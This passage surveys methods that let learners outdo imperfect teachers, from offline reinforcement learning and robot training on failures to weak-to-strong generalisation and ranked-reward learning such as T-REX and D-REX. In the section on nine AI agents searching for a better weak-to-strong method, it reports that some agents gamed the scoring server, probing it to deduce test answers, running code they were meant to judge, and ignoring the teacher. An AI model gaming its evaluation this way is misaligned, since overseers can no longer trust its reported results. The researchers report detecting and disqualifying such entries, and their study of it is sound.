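Kumar and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee much better results than cloning when the records come from a perfect expert. With such records, both cloning and offline reinforcement learning fail only in states that the records lack. Offline reinforcement learning can still do better with nearly perfect data if the learner starts from different places than the expert did, or if only a few states are critical. For example, a robot crossing a hall can head for the door in many slightly different directions, but it has to be precise at the doorway. A learner that knows the reward can settle on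 any good direction in the hall, while a clone is trained to match the expert's exact choices. This advantage disappears on a cliff path, where every step is critical.

Their more surprising prediction was that offline reinforcement learning on noisy data could beat cloning on the same amount of expert data, but only if the task is long and the noise spreads the records over the situations the best policy is likely to meet. They tested this on three simulated robot tasks. A scripted expert produced the clean data, and a noisy version of that expert produced the rest, including failures. The figures are success rates.

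| Task | Cloning, expert data | Offline learning, expert data | Offline learning, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the noisy data, which showed the learner what happens away from the expert's path. But the noisy teacher was still an expert, with noise added, so these results provide little evidence about teachers who never come near a good solution.

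Offline reinforcement learning also needed careful tuning. Without it, the method often did no better than cloning on expert data, and sometimes much worse. In a large simulated maze, cloning succeeded on about 5% of attempts and offline reinforcement learning on none, tuned or not. On Atari games, full offline reinforcement learning clearly outperformed a simpler method that estimated the value of the teachers' own behaviour and improved on it just once. Repeated improvement matters most when good stretches are rare in the demonstrations.

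### Robots that learn from failed attempts

Robotics researchers now use failures on a much larger scale to train models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. According to Physical Intelligence, a company that builds such models, demonstrations alone can easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but getting it to succeed every time is very hard. *Failing Forward* (2026) points out that a model trained only on successes often cannot recover from an error. *WorldGuide* (2026) describes a related problem called success bias. A network trained only on successes to predict the results of actions tends to represent failed states as close to successful ones, so its predictions stay optimistic after something has gone wrong.

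In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used a method called Recap to teach robots to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. The robots started from human demonstrations and then practised. People labelled each attempt a success or a failure, and sometimes took over to correct a mistake. The reward was minus one for every time step, with a large extra penalty for failing.

A separate network learned to predict the total reward still to come, which for a successful attempt is minus the number of steps remaining. The program labeled a movement with the text "Advantage: positive" if it left the robot better off than the network had predicted by more than a set threshold, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The robot's policy learned to imitate all the movements with their labels, and the researchers then ran it with the positive label. Because each movement has its own label,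 movements in a good stretch of a failed attempt can still be labeled positive. The program always labeled corrections by human experts positive, on the assumption that they were right.

Recap more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour on the espresso and varied laundry tasks, and roughly halved the failure rate. These results were compared with earlier stages of training and with other algorithms, but not with the people who had operated the robots. They therefore show that practice improves on imitation, but not whether, or by how much, the robots outperformed their teachers.

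Recap's value network averages the outcomes that followed each state, instead of taking the maximum as the Bellman backup does. Amin and colleagues accept that this is less optimal in theory, but found it simple and highly reliable. An average is good enough for Ann and Bob. The trip from B to C takes 8.5 minutes on average, so taking the quick road to B gives an expected total of 13.5 minutes, better than the usual 17. The quick road out of B is also faster than average.

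An average can mislead when the good way to continue is rare. Suppose nine drivers in ten take the slow road out of B. The average time from B is 11.3 minutes, so a trip through B appears to take 16.3 minutes. A route through another junction that always takes 14 minutes would look better, although the best route through B takes 10. Further practice can correct the estimate, but only if the learner still sometimes passes through B.

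In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) used labels more simply, without training a value network for their new model. Their training data included poor demonstrations, failures and attempts by earlier robots. They labelled each attempt with its length and a quality score from 1 to 5, and marked the parts where the robot made a mistake. At run time they asked the model for a quality of 5, no mistakes, and a speed that only about 15% of the recorded attempts had reached. This single model matched robots that had practised individual tasks with Recap, and it folded varied laundry and built boxes faster than they did. It did worse on all these tasks when the researchers left out either the labels or the robots' own attempts.

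Some of this skill came from the practised robots, whose attempts were in the data. A model also could not have found the best route from A to C using speed labels for whole attempts, since Ann's and Bob's trips would have the same label. With labels for parts of an attempt, it could distinguish the quick legs from the slow ones.

A robot can also use its failures to work out what it should have done. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*, trained one network to predict the results of movements and another to estimate how close a situation is to success. They trained both first on videos of people and then on the robot's own attempts. When an attempt fails but is still recoverable, the program generates several corrective movements, predicts where each would lead and adds the best one to the training data.

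On five real tasks, this method succeeded 85.3% of the time, compared with 41.3% for cloning expert demonstrations and 61.3% for Recap without human corrections. Recap normally includes those corrections, so it can probably do better than this. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) applies a similar idea before the robot moves. Its planner learns from successful and failed demonstrations and discards action sequences that are likely to fail.

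The labels also determine which human preferences the robot learns. In one Recap test, a folded shirt counted as a success only if the collar faced up, because the researchers wanted to see whether practice could remove the habit of folding it face down. Someone first had to notice the habit and write the rule. Asking for high speed, like rewarding progress alone, can also make the robot less careful where the operators had good reason to be cautious.

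### Learning from the records of a search

The teacher can also be a program that solves a puzzle by searching, and the demonstration can include its dead ends. Two projects from 2024 trained small language models from scratch on records of such searches. The models had no other knowledge to draw on, so researchers can distinguish what they gained by imitation from what they gained by practising afterwards.

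*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used the number game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player can make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44 by calculating 74 − 44 = 30, 36 − 24 = 12 and 30 − 12 = 18. The teachers were 12 search strategies guided by crude rules of thumb, such as preferring numbers whose sum is near the target. They produced written records of 500,000 searches, only 57% of which reached the target.

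A model trained on these records solved 51% of new problems. A second model, trained on clean, correct solutions to all 500,000 problems, solved only 26%. The first model had fewer correct solutions to learn from, but it could try a combination, reject it and go back, while the second had to be right the first time. With imitation alone, the first model still did slightly worse than its teachers' average, though unlike them it had to do its own arithmetic and keep track of the search in text.

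The researchers then trained the model further on its own attempts. In one method, they had it attempt the training problems many times and retrained it on 100,000 of its correct attempts. Three rounds of this raised its accuracy by about 5 percentage points. A reinforcement-learning method that rewarded correct and short searches raised it by about 6. The resulting overall accuracy, around 57%, is close to the success rate of the records it first learned from.

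Better evidence that the models went beyond their teachers comes from problems the teachers had failed to solve. The improved models solved about 36% of a sample of problems whose recorded search had failed, although another of the 12 strategies might have solved many of those. They solved only about 4% of 10,000 problems that none of the strategies could solve, but they could not have done this just by choosing the right strategy for each problem.

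Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A∗*, started from a much better teacher, A∗ (pronounced "A-star"), a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. At each step, A∗ explores the position with the lowest sum of the distance so far and the estimated distance remaining. The researchers trained models on records of its searches in mazes and in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked spots and one wrong push can make it unsolvable. They made A∗ break ties at random so that the models would learn to search in more than one way.

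After imitation training, the smallest Sokoban model optimally solved 90.8% of 200 new puzzles, with searches about as long as A∗'s. It then wrote 32 searches for each training puzzle. The researchers replaced the original record with the shortest of these if it was shorter than the original and ended in an optimal solution. After three rounds of retraining, the model, now called Searchformer, optimally solved 93.7% of the new puzzles, with searches 26.8% shorter than A∗'s.

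The whole reduction in search length came from self-improvement. The improvement is also limited, because A∗ always finds an optimal solution and the comparison of lengths covers only puzzles that the model solved optimally. A shorter search does not necessarily take less computation either, since a transformer does far more calculation per step than A∗.

Self-improvement of this kind depends on the model sometimes succeeding on its own. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) gives the Countdown model the first steps of an optimal solution as a hint. The more steps it receives, the more often the rest of its search succeeds. However, searches with long hints look less like the model's own, and training on them may damage its ability to search.

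### Schedules and routes without good labels

Routing and scheduling suit such methods because good answers to large problems take a lot of computation. A model trained on quick approximate solutions also learns their flaws. In *Projecting Latent RL Actions*, Terranova, Cabellos-Aparicio and colleagues (2026) give the difficulty of obtaining labelled solutions as one reason for the growing interest in reinforcement learning for problems on graphs. In reinforcement learning, the reward comes from the objective itself, such as the length of a delivery tour.

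An imperfect solver can still provide useful guidance. In *Teacher-Aware Evolution of Heuristic Programs from Learned Optimization Policies*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) tried this on several problems, including job-shop scheduling. Each job in that problem needs a series of operations on different machines, and the aim is to finish the last job as early as possible. A language model writes short programs that choose the next operation to schedule. The system tests the programs, keeps the promising ones and asks the language model to revise them.

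The teacher is a separately trained neural network. The system runs it on the situations that the programs encounter and gives the language model examples where the teacher's decisions differ from the programs'. Agreement with the teacher makes a program more likely to be kept for the next round, but the final choice depends only on the length of the schedules.

On random problems of the smallest size tested, the resulting schedules had an average length of 913, compared with 977 for the teacher. But two similar systems that had no teacher averaged 921 and 925, so most of the improvement came from searching for a better score. The teacher's advice shortened the schedules by about another 1%. On the next larger size, schedules averaged 1,372 with a teacher and 1,378 with the better-known of the two systems that had none, a difference smaller than the spread of either method's results.

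## Strong models trained on the labels of weaker ones

A learner that already knows something about the task can sometimes outperform a single teacher, even without the score that stitching needs or the many answers with different errors that voting needs. Suppose a new clerk at the delivery depot marks a hundred junctions as safe or dangerous and gets some wrong. An experienced driver who reads the list will soon see what the clerk was trying to mark, and could then judge other junctions better than the clerk.

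*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a large language model can outperform a smaller one that supervises it. People may have to train AI systems whose work they cannot reliably judge. To study this problem, the researchers, then at OpenAI, used the small model to stand in for people and the large one for the more capable system. They call it weak-to-strong generalisation when the large model does better than its supervisor.

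### The experiment and its measure

Both models start out pretrained, which means that they have learned to predict a large body of text. Fine-tuning then trains them further on a particular task. The experiment has three steps:

1. The researchers fine-tune the small model on correct answers. This weak supervisor then labels a fresh set of examples, making some mistakes.
2. They fine-tune the large model, the strong student, on those labels. It never sees a correct answer.
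3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers. This strong ceiling shows what the large model can do with good labels.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the ceiling 80% and the student 75%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, has a PGR of 0. A PGR of 1 means that the bad labels did not lower the student's accuracy.

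Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every combination, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the task. On 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about language, common sense and ethics, the PGR was above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often exceeded 50% with the largest students. On chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best first move, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, the PGR on these puzzles fell as the student got larger.

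The third task was reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of two ChatGPT answers a human rater preferred. It is the closest of the three to learning what people want, and it had the worst results. The PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. The raters' own choices counted as the correct answers, so a student with a PGR of 100% would have predicted those choices as well as a model trained on them directly, including any mistakes that most raters shared.

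The researchers found a different improvement for each task. For the yes-or-no questions, they added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when the labels disagree. In its simplest form, this means training on a weighted average of the supervisor's label and the student's current answer. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, the student leans towards "no" (counted as 0) and the two have equal weight, the new target for "yes" is 0.35, which favours "no". With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence term raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the student was small, it did slightly worse than plain training.

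In chess, it helped to increase model size in stages, with each model labelling data for a somewhat larger one. For reward modelling, the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, without ratings. This raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20%.

### What a replication found

The interpretability team at the research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with a supervisor of half a billion parameters (Qwen1.5) and a student of 8 billion (Llama 3). On 4 of the 25 datasets, all the models were nearly perfect, so there was no gap to recover. The student beat its supervisor on the other 21. The basic effect therefore does not depend on OpenAI's models or data.

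The improvements were less robust. The confidence term beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average benefit could be due to chance (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another). This is consistent with the original finding, because Burns and colleagues had also seen little benefit at these model sizes. EleutherAI also tried two other training objectives, and had the student relabel its own training data and start again. Neither approach helped consistently. Simple classifiers built on the student's internal activations did worse than ordinary training, whether the team used them to make the predictions, to correct the labels or to discard the most suspicious tenth of the labels.

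### Why the student does not copy every mistake

One explanation is that the student already learned the right concept in pretraining. A model that has read millions of reviews has some internal representation of whether a review is favourable. The supervisor's labels mostly agree with this representation, so fine-tuning can fit most of them by connecting the representation to the output. To fit the supervisor's mistakes as well, the student would have to learn a new and more complicated pattern.

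Burns and colleagues found some direct evidence for this using linear probes, which predict an answer from a weighted sum of a network's internal activations. A probe trained on correct answers was right 72% of the time on the original model and 78% after fine-tuning on weak labels, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on correct answers. Training on the flawed labels had made the correct concept easier to find in the activations. Larger students also agreed less with their supervisor than smaller ones, although larger networks should be able to memorise arbitrary mistakes more easily.

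Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied when models develop the ability to outperform a weaker supervisor. They took 154 versions of one language model and 317 of another, saved throughout pretraining, and fine-tuned each on a weaker supervisor's labels for how helpful or harmless an answer was. The earliest versions, including about the first 15 of one model, did not outperform the supervisor. Later versions did, and then the gain levelled off.

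The gain was also larger when a linear probe could read the concept more accurately from the pretrained model, and in one case the probe's accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in the gain. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers left the pretrained network unchanged and trained only a linear layer on top of it, so the student and the probe were both linear classifiers using the same activations. The timing is better evidence because it shows that the same labels are useless to a model that has not yet learned much.

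A student can surpass a teacher that knows more than it does if the two know different things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a teacher with 70% accuracy. It attributes the improvement to each model getting right some of the questions that the other gets wrong.

### A theorem on the size of the gain

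A student may also fail to copy mistakes because it cannot represent them. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this idea into a theorem about predicting numbers. Let f be the true function, g the teacher's and s the student's. The distance between two functions is their average squared difference over the inputs:

d(a, b) = E[(a(x) − b(x))²]

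The theorem makes three assumptions. The functions available to the student form a convex set, which means that the set contains every weighted average of any two of its members. This holds if training adjusts only the last, linear layer of a network. The set also contains the truth f. Finally, training finds the function in the set that is closest to g. Nothing is assumed about the teacher's errors. Then

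d(s, f) ≤ d(g, f) − d(s, g)

The student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit, d(s, g), which is how far the student's predictions remain from the teacher's labels after training.

The proof is short. Move from s a small fraction t of the way towards f. The new function is still in the set, because the set is convex, so it cannot be closer to g than s is. Its distance to g is

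d(s, g) − 2t · E[(g − s)(f − s)] + t² · d(s, f)

For very small t the last term is negligible, so this can only be as large as d(s, g) if E[(g − s)(f − s)] is zero or negative. Expanding the teacher's error around s gives

d(g, f) = d(s, g) + d(s, f) − 2 · E[(g − s)(f − s)]

and since the final term cannot reduce the total, d(g, f) is at least d(s, g) + d(s, f), which is the theorem.

Suppose a trip takes 10 minutes at any time of day, and half of all trips are in the morning and half in the evening. A teacher estimates 13 minutes for mornings and 9 for evenings, so its average squared error is (9 + 1)/2 = 5. The student can only give one estimate for the whole day, and the one that best fits the teacher's labels is 11. Its misfit with the labels is 4 and its true error is 1, which is exactly the 5 − 4 that the theorem allows. A student that could give separate estimates for mornings and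 evenings would have copied the teacher perfectly and had the same error of 5.

Suppose instead that mornings do take 13 minutes and evenings 9. The teacher is now perfect, and the same student, still answering 11, has an error of 4. The second assumption has failed because the truth is no longer among the student's options. The labels are the same in both cases, so a student too simple to copy the teacher's mistake will also miss a real distinction that looks like it.

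In practice the assumption holds only roughly. Charikar and colleagues show that the result still holds, with extra error terms, if the student can come close to the truth and sees enough labels. In the language and image experiments of *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025), gain rose with misfit but was consistently smaller, mainly because the strong models had some error even when trained on correct labels. Gain and misfit matched better when the weak and strong models were measured against the best strong model instead of the truth.

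### A more accurate teacher can be a worse one

In the example, the teacher's errors of +3 and −1 combine a shared overestimate of 1 minute with a difference between morning and evening. The student removed the difference but kept the whole overestimate. A second teacher that predicts 12 minutes for every trip is more accurate than the first, with an average squared error of 4 rather than 5. But its student also predicts 12 minutes and has an average squared error of 4, compared with 1 for the first teacher's student.

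Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this in general for students whose output depends linearly on the labels. A teacher's value depends on the errors that the student can represent, and weighting several teachers by their accuracy can be arbitrarily worse than the best weighting. Comparing the teachers with one another does not solve the problem, because an error they all share does not show up in their disagreements. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same unlabelled data, the same teachers' answers and the same trained students. In one, a student trained on a given teacher's labels does better than that teacher, and in the other it does worse.

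A few correct labels can be enough to choose between teachers. If one of the teachers above leads to an estimate of 11 minutes and the other to 12, a handful of timed trips will show which is closer. In Li and Cai's setting, choosing how to weight m teachers requires estimating at most m − 1 unknown quantities, however large the student is.

### When the gain grows and when it vanishes

Large networks can represent most of their teachers' mistakes, so it matters when their training stops. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) worked out how much a student can gain from stopping at the right moment. Their networks have two layers, and the first is random and fixed. The teacher is narrow but trained as well as its width allows, and the student is infinitely wide. The researchers scale the problem so that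 always answering zero gives an error of 1.

The student starts with an error of 1 and, if training continues forever, ends with exactly the teacher's error. Partway through training, its error can be lower than both. This is because networks of this kind learn broad patterns quickly and fine ones slowly. If the truth is a broad pattern and the teacher's errors are mostly fine ones, there is a period when the student has learned the truth but hardly any of the errors.

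Oliveira and Paquette show that, whenever training stops, the student's error is at best of the order of the square of the teacher's, so a teacher with an error of 0.01 could produce a student with an error of around 0.0001. Stopping at the right time achieves this if the truth consists of patterns of a single degree of fineness. They assume that the random features behave like Gaussian ones, which their simulations support. If the truth mixes broad and fine patterns, each part needs a different stopping time and the gain may be smaller. If the teacher is too narrow to learn the pattern at all, its error stays of order 1, and so does the student's.

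Stopping training early can therefore keep a student from learning fine detail as well as the teacher's mistakes. For example, if drivers avoid one street only when a nearby school is closing, the student may miss this pattern.

Limiting the number of labels can have the same effect as limiting training time. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) studied a teacher and a student with the same capacity and training method, and trained both until they fitted their data exactly. The student still beat the teacher when the number of teacher-labelled examples was intermediate. With too few, it learned too little, and with too many, it also learned the teacher's noise. In a second model, where the student was larger, additional labels helped in one regime as long as the student was wide enough. Zeinalpour and Najafi note that a large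 study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) also found that, beyond some point, more teacher-labelled examples eliminated the gain.

In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a student's error cannot fall faster than its teacher's as the amount of data grows if the teacher was tuned as well as possible. If the teacher was badly tuned in a way that made it too sensitive to noise, a well-chosen student's error always falls faster. In some cases the student's error falls at the best possible rate even though the teacher's error doesn't shrink with more data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, describe a similar effect in linear models, where the student filters out noise left over from the teacher's training.

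These results all concern much simpler systems than language models, but language models also improve at first and then get worse. Burns and colleagues found that students began to overfit their supervisor's errors before finishing one pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment, which they identified by checking against correct answers, improved the results considerably. Oh and colleagues (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, derived the same pattern for a type of neural network given plenty of data. The student first corrects wrong labels, then gets worse if training continues.

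### Nine AI agents search for a better method

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had almost closed the gap on one dataset. The technical account, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion, both Qwen models. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers was better, much like the reward modelling on which the 2023 methods had done badly.

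Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23. Then nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem for five days, a combined 800 hours. Each had its own workspace and started from a different, vaguely worded direction. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings and code. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

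Another of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, uses the student's prior knowledge to find the teacher's mistakes. Before any fine-tuning, the strong model compares each pair of answers under several phrasings and in both orders. The method then estimates how likely the weak teacher is to be wrong on each example, based on the teacher's confidence, the strong model's preference and whether the two agree. It combines these using Bayes' rule to get the probability that each label is correct. The strong model trains on the corrected labels, and the method repeats the estimate twice with the improved student. Another method kept only the half of the labels that best matched the strong model's internal grouping of the examples, and reached 0.75. EleutherAI had tried a cruder version without success.

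The comparison between people and agents was uneven because the agents had more working time and were free to invent methods. They could also submit unlimited attempts to a server that returned the PGR. The server computed the PGR from correct answers, so the search for a method relied heavily on those answers, although no student trained on them directly. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test data had in effect become validation data, which is used to choose between methods.

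Some agents exploited this by trying many random starting points and keeping the one that scored best, or by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score to work out individual test answers. In coding tasks, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it used that answer and ignored the teacher. The researchers say they detected and disqualified such entries.

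Tests on other data are therefore more informative than the 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's announcement, reports how the two best methods did on tasks for which the agents had not developed them:

| Method | Chat preferences | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' best | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Agents' second best | not given | 0.75 | worse than no method |
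| People's best | 0.23 | not given | about half of 0.47 |

The researchers adjusted the methods' settings for the new tasks but left the methods unchanged. The second method relied on the strong model's untrained judgement, which was much worse on code than on mathematics.

Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's own training system and data on which chat answers people found helpful. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. The announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical account identifies it as the Bayesian one with a PGR of 0.78, so the method that reached 0.97 may not have been tried at that scale. Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the base model, whose preferences between the answers were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect that a better way of asking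 the model would have brought out stronger preferences. The result fits the view that a student model can overcome its teacher's mistakes only where it already clearly favors the right answer.

### People as the weak supervisors

Burns and colleagues give two reasons their experiment may be easier than the problem it represents. The first is that the pretraining text probably included questions much like those in the tests, along with people's answers, so the student had already seen the right concept in use. A future system may have abilities that no text describes, and these may be harder to bring out with weak labels.

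To test whether the effect requires examples of the answers in pretraining, the researchers used image models trained with DINO, a method that uses pictures without labels. AlexNet, a much weaker image classifier, supplied the labels for the student. The performance gap recovered (PGR) was between about 40% and 60%, so the effect does not require such examples. However, people are good at recognising objects in pictures, so the result leaves open how a student would fare on a concept that its supervisors barely understand.

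The second difference is that a language model has read an enormous amount about how people make mistakes, but very little about how small neural networks do. Networks can learn to predict human errors. Maia, for example, can predict the exact blunder a chess player will make. A student with human supervisors may therefore learn to predict what they would say, because that fits the labels better than the truth does.

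In EleutherAI's Bayesian account, the labels are always stronger evidence for the supervisor's way of judging than for the truth, so the student can learn the truth only if its prior strongly favors it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no labels are wrong. A student that has learned the truth and treats the errors as random needs about 470 extra bits to specify which labels are wrong. A rule that predicts the errors perfectly explains the labels better if adding it takes fewer than 470 bits. Such a rule would probably be long for a small network's odd mistakes, but a pretrained student may already have learned most of the rule for human mistakes. The threshold also grows with the data, to about 4,700 bits for 10,000 labels at the same error rate, so collecting more labels from the same people makes the problem worse.

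Burns and colleagues warn against relying on the seemingly reassuring finding that larger students agree less with their supervisors. Their students had not learned to imitate weak models during pretraining, so students that have learned to imitate people may do worse than these results suggest. Tests on human preference data do not settle the question either, because they treat human judgement as the correct answer, so a student succeeds by predicting what its human supervisor would say.

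One response is to train without the supervisor's labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduces a method that fine-tunes a model on labels it generates itself, chosen to be as coherent with one another as possible. On tests of mathematics, truthfulness and the quality of chatbot answers, the method matched training on correct labels and outperformed training on crowdworkers' labels. It also outperformed training on human labels by a wide margin on tasks where the models were far better than people. An assistant trained this way matched one trained on high-quality human labels on average, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

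This is the strongest evidence that human labels can hold a capable model back. The method works where the wanted concept is also the most coherent one to the model, but nothing in the method guarantees that. It could instead pick out "what most people would say", which is also a coherent concept. EleutherAI raises a similar concern about student models that relabel their own data. After many rounds, they might settle on whatever pattern is most natural to them, even if it is unrelated to the task.

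Another reply is to use the labels selectively. *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes learning when to trust the weak teacher, because students tend to inherit systematic mistakes and because confident wrong labels can do severe damage on unfamiliar kinds of data. But a student can only detect a wrong label using what it has already learned, so it will keep the mistakes it shares with its teacher. EleutherAI concludes that someone still has to check the result against answers more reliable than ordinary human supervision. Such answers are often available for mathematical problems and computer programs, but for a preference they may not exist outside the person who holds it. Pretraining can teach a model what a dangerous road is, and flawed labels may be enough to elicit that concept, but neither shows how many minutes a particular driver would give up to avoid one.

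## Inferring a reward and optimising it beyond the demonstrations

A learner that knew what its teacher was trying to do could try to do it better. The usual inverse reinforcement learning algorithms seldom beat the teacher by much, although the approach looks suited to doing so. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) attribute this to the algorithms' search for a reward that makes the demonstrations appear nearly optimal. If a nervous driver brakes at every parked car, such an algorithm tends to assign a high reward to braking, and optimising that reward produces the same nervous driving.

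To do better than the demonstrations, the learner needs some information about what counts as an improvement. Researchers have obtained this information from rankings, random noise, knowledge of which features are good, and the point at which a demonstration ends.

### T-REX: a reward that explains a ranking

Brown and colleagues start from several demonstrations that someone has put in order from worst to best. Their method, T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation), looks for a reward that explains the order. It needs no scores and no record of the teacher's actions, only the states in each demonstration. It works as follows:

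1. Pick two demonstrations, where j ranks above i, and cut a short piece of equal length from each.
2. Have a neural network assign a reward to every state in both pieces, and add these up to get the totals Jᵢ and Jⱼ.
3. Turn the totals into a predicted probability that j is the better one: P = exp(Jⱼ) / (exp(Jᵢ) + exp(Jⱼ)).
4. Adjust the network to reduce the loss, which is the sum of −log P over many such pairs.
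5. Use an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm to find a policy that collects as much of the learned reward as possible.

The formula in step 3 is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with β equal to 1. If the network gives the better piece a total of 4 and the worse one a total of 3, P is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the totals are swapped, P is 27% and the loss is 1.31. A reward of zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, does badly here because it gives every demonstration the same total and so can't rank one above another.

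Cutting the demonstrations into pieces produces far more training examples. Twelve demonstrations form only 66 pairs, but for most of the video games the researchers drew 6,000 pairs of pieces. Some of the labels are wrong, because a poor attempt can contain a good stretch. In the games, the researchers also made sure that the piece from the better attempt never started earlier than the piece from the worse one, to avoid comparing the late stages of bad games with the early stages of good ones.

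The demonstrations came from a reinforcement-learning program at different points in its training on eight Atari games. The researchers ranked the demonstrations by their true scores, but hid the score display from the network that learned the reward. Each T-REX figure below is an average over 30 plays of a game, from the best of three training runs.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
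| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, often by a wide margin. This shows that it can outperform a weak teacher on a known measure, but the evidence that it recovered what the score rewards is more mixed. In five games, the learned reward rose and fell with the true score, even for attempts much better than any demonstration. In Pong, the network learned to give higher rewards to long games with no clear winner. In Q*bert, the learned reward tracked the score poorly, and the agent's huge score came from a repeatable trick that no demonstration contained, luring an enemy off the edge of the board.

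Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX on three simulated robots whose task was to run forward. It outran the demonstrations with two of them, but with the third, a four-legged robot called Ant, it did worse than the demonstrator at one of the two skill levels tested. The reward in these tests combined what T-REX learned from the ranking with a standard penalty for using too much force, which the researchers call a safety prior.

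Most users couldn't supply a ranking based on the true score, so the researchers also tested less accurate ones. On one robot task, T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of the pairs. For the Atari games, the researchers gave crowdworkers a short description of each game's goal, asked them to compare videos of the attempts, and took the most common of six answers. The resulting rankings agreed with the true score on only 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, yet T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. On the robot tasks, assuming that later attempts were better than earlier ones worked about as well as the true ranking in most cases. That assumption suits a teacher who is still improving, but it would miss any aim the teacher had met from the start.

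### D-REX: making the ranking out of noise

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation), a method that needs no human rankings. D-REX first clones the demonstrator, then adds noise by making the clone take a random action with probability ε and otherwise do what it learned. The clone performs about as well as the demonstrator on average when ε is near zero, and behaves at random when ε is 1. D-REX ranks less noisy attempts higher and passes the ranking to T-REX.

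For Atari games, the researchers used ten demonstrations and five noise levels between 2% and 100%. The clone played 20 times at each level, giving 100 ranked attempts. For two simulated robots, they started from a single demonstration. The final policies beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. The exception was Pong, where the policy lost by an average of 9.5 points although the demonstrator usually won. One robot, HalfCheetah, scored 973, compared with 188 for its demonstration. The Atari scores rose by 39% on average, excluding Q*bert, where the policy exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

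D-REX assumes only that the demonstrator does better than chance and that more noise makes the clone worse. But noise disrupts everything the demonstrator does consistently, including mistakes. Suppose a driver always slows down for crossings, which is sensible, and always takes a detour because of a market that closed years ago, which is not. Random steering and braking would disrupt both habits, so the learned reward could favour both. The ranking separates the demonstrator's behaviour from random behaviour, so it can remove jitter and lapses but may preserve systematic errors.

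### When improvement is guaranteed

Brown, Goo and Niekum also worked out a condition under which a learned reward is certain to lead beyond the demonstrations. They treat the learned reward as a weighted sum of features, with the sizes of the weights adding up to no more than 1. The learned policy beats the demonstrations on the true reward if

J(best) − J(demonstrations) > d + 2e / (1 − γ)

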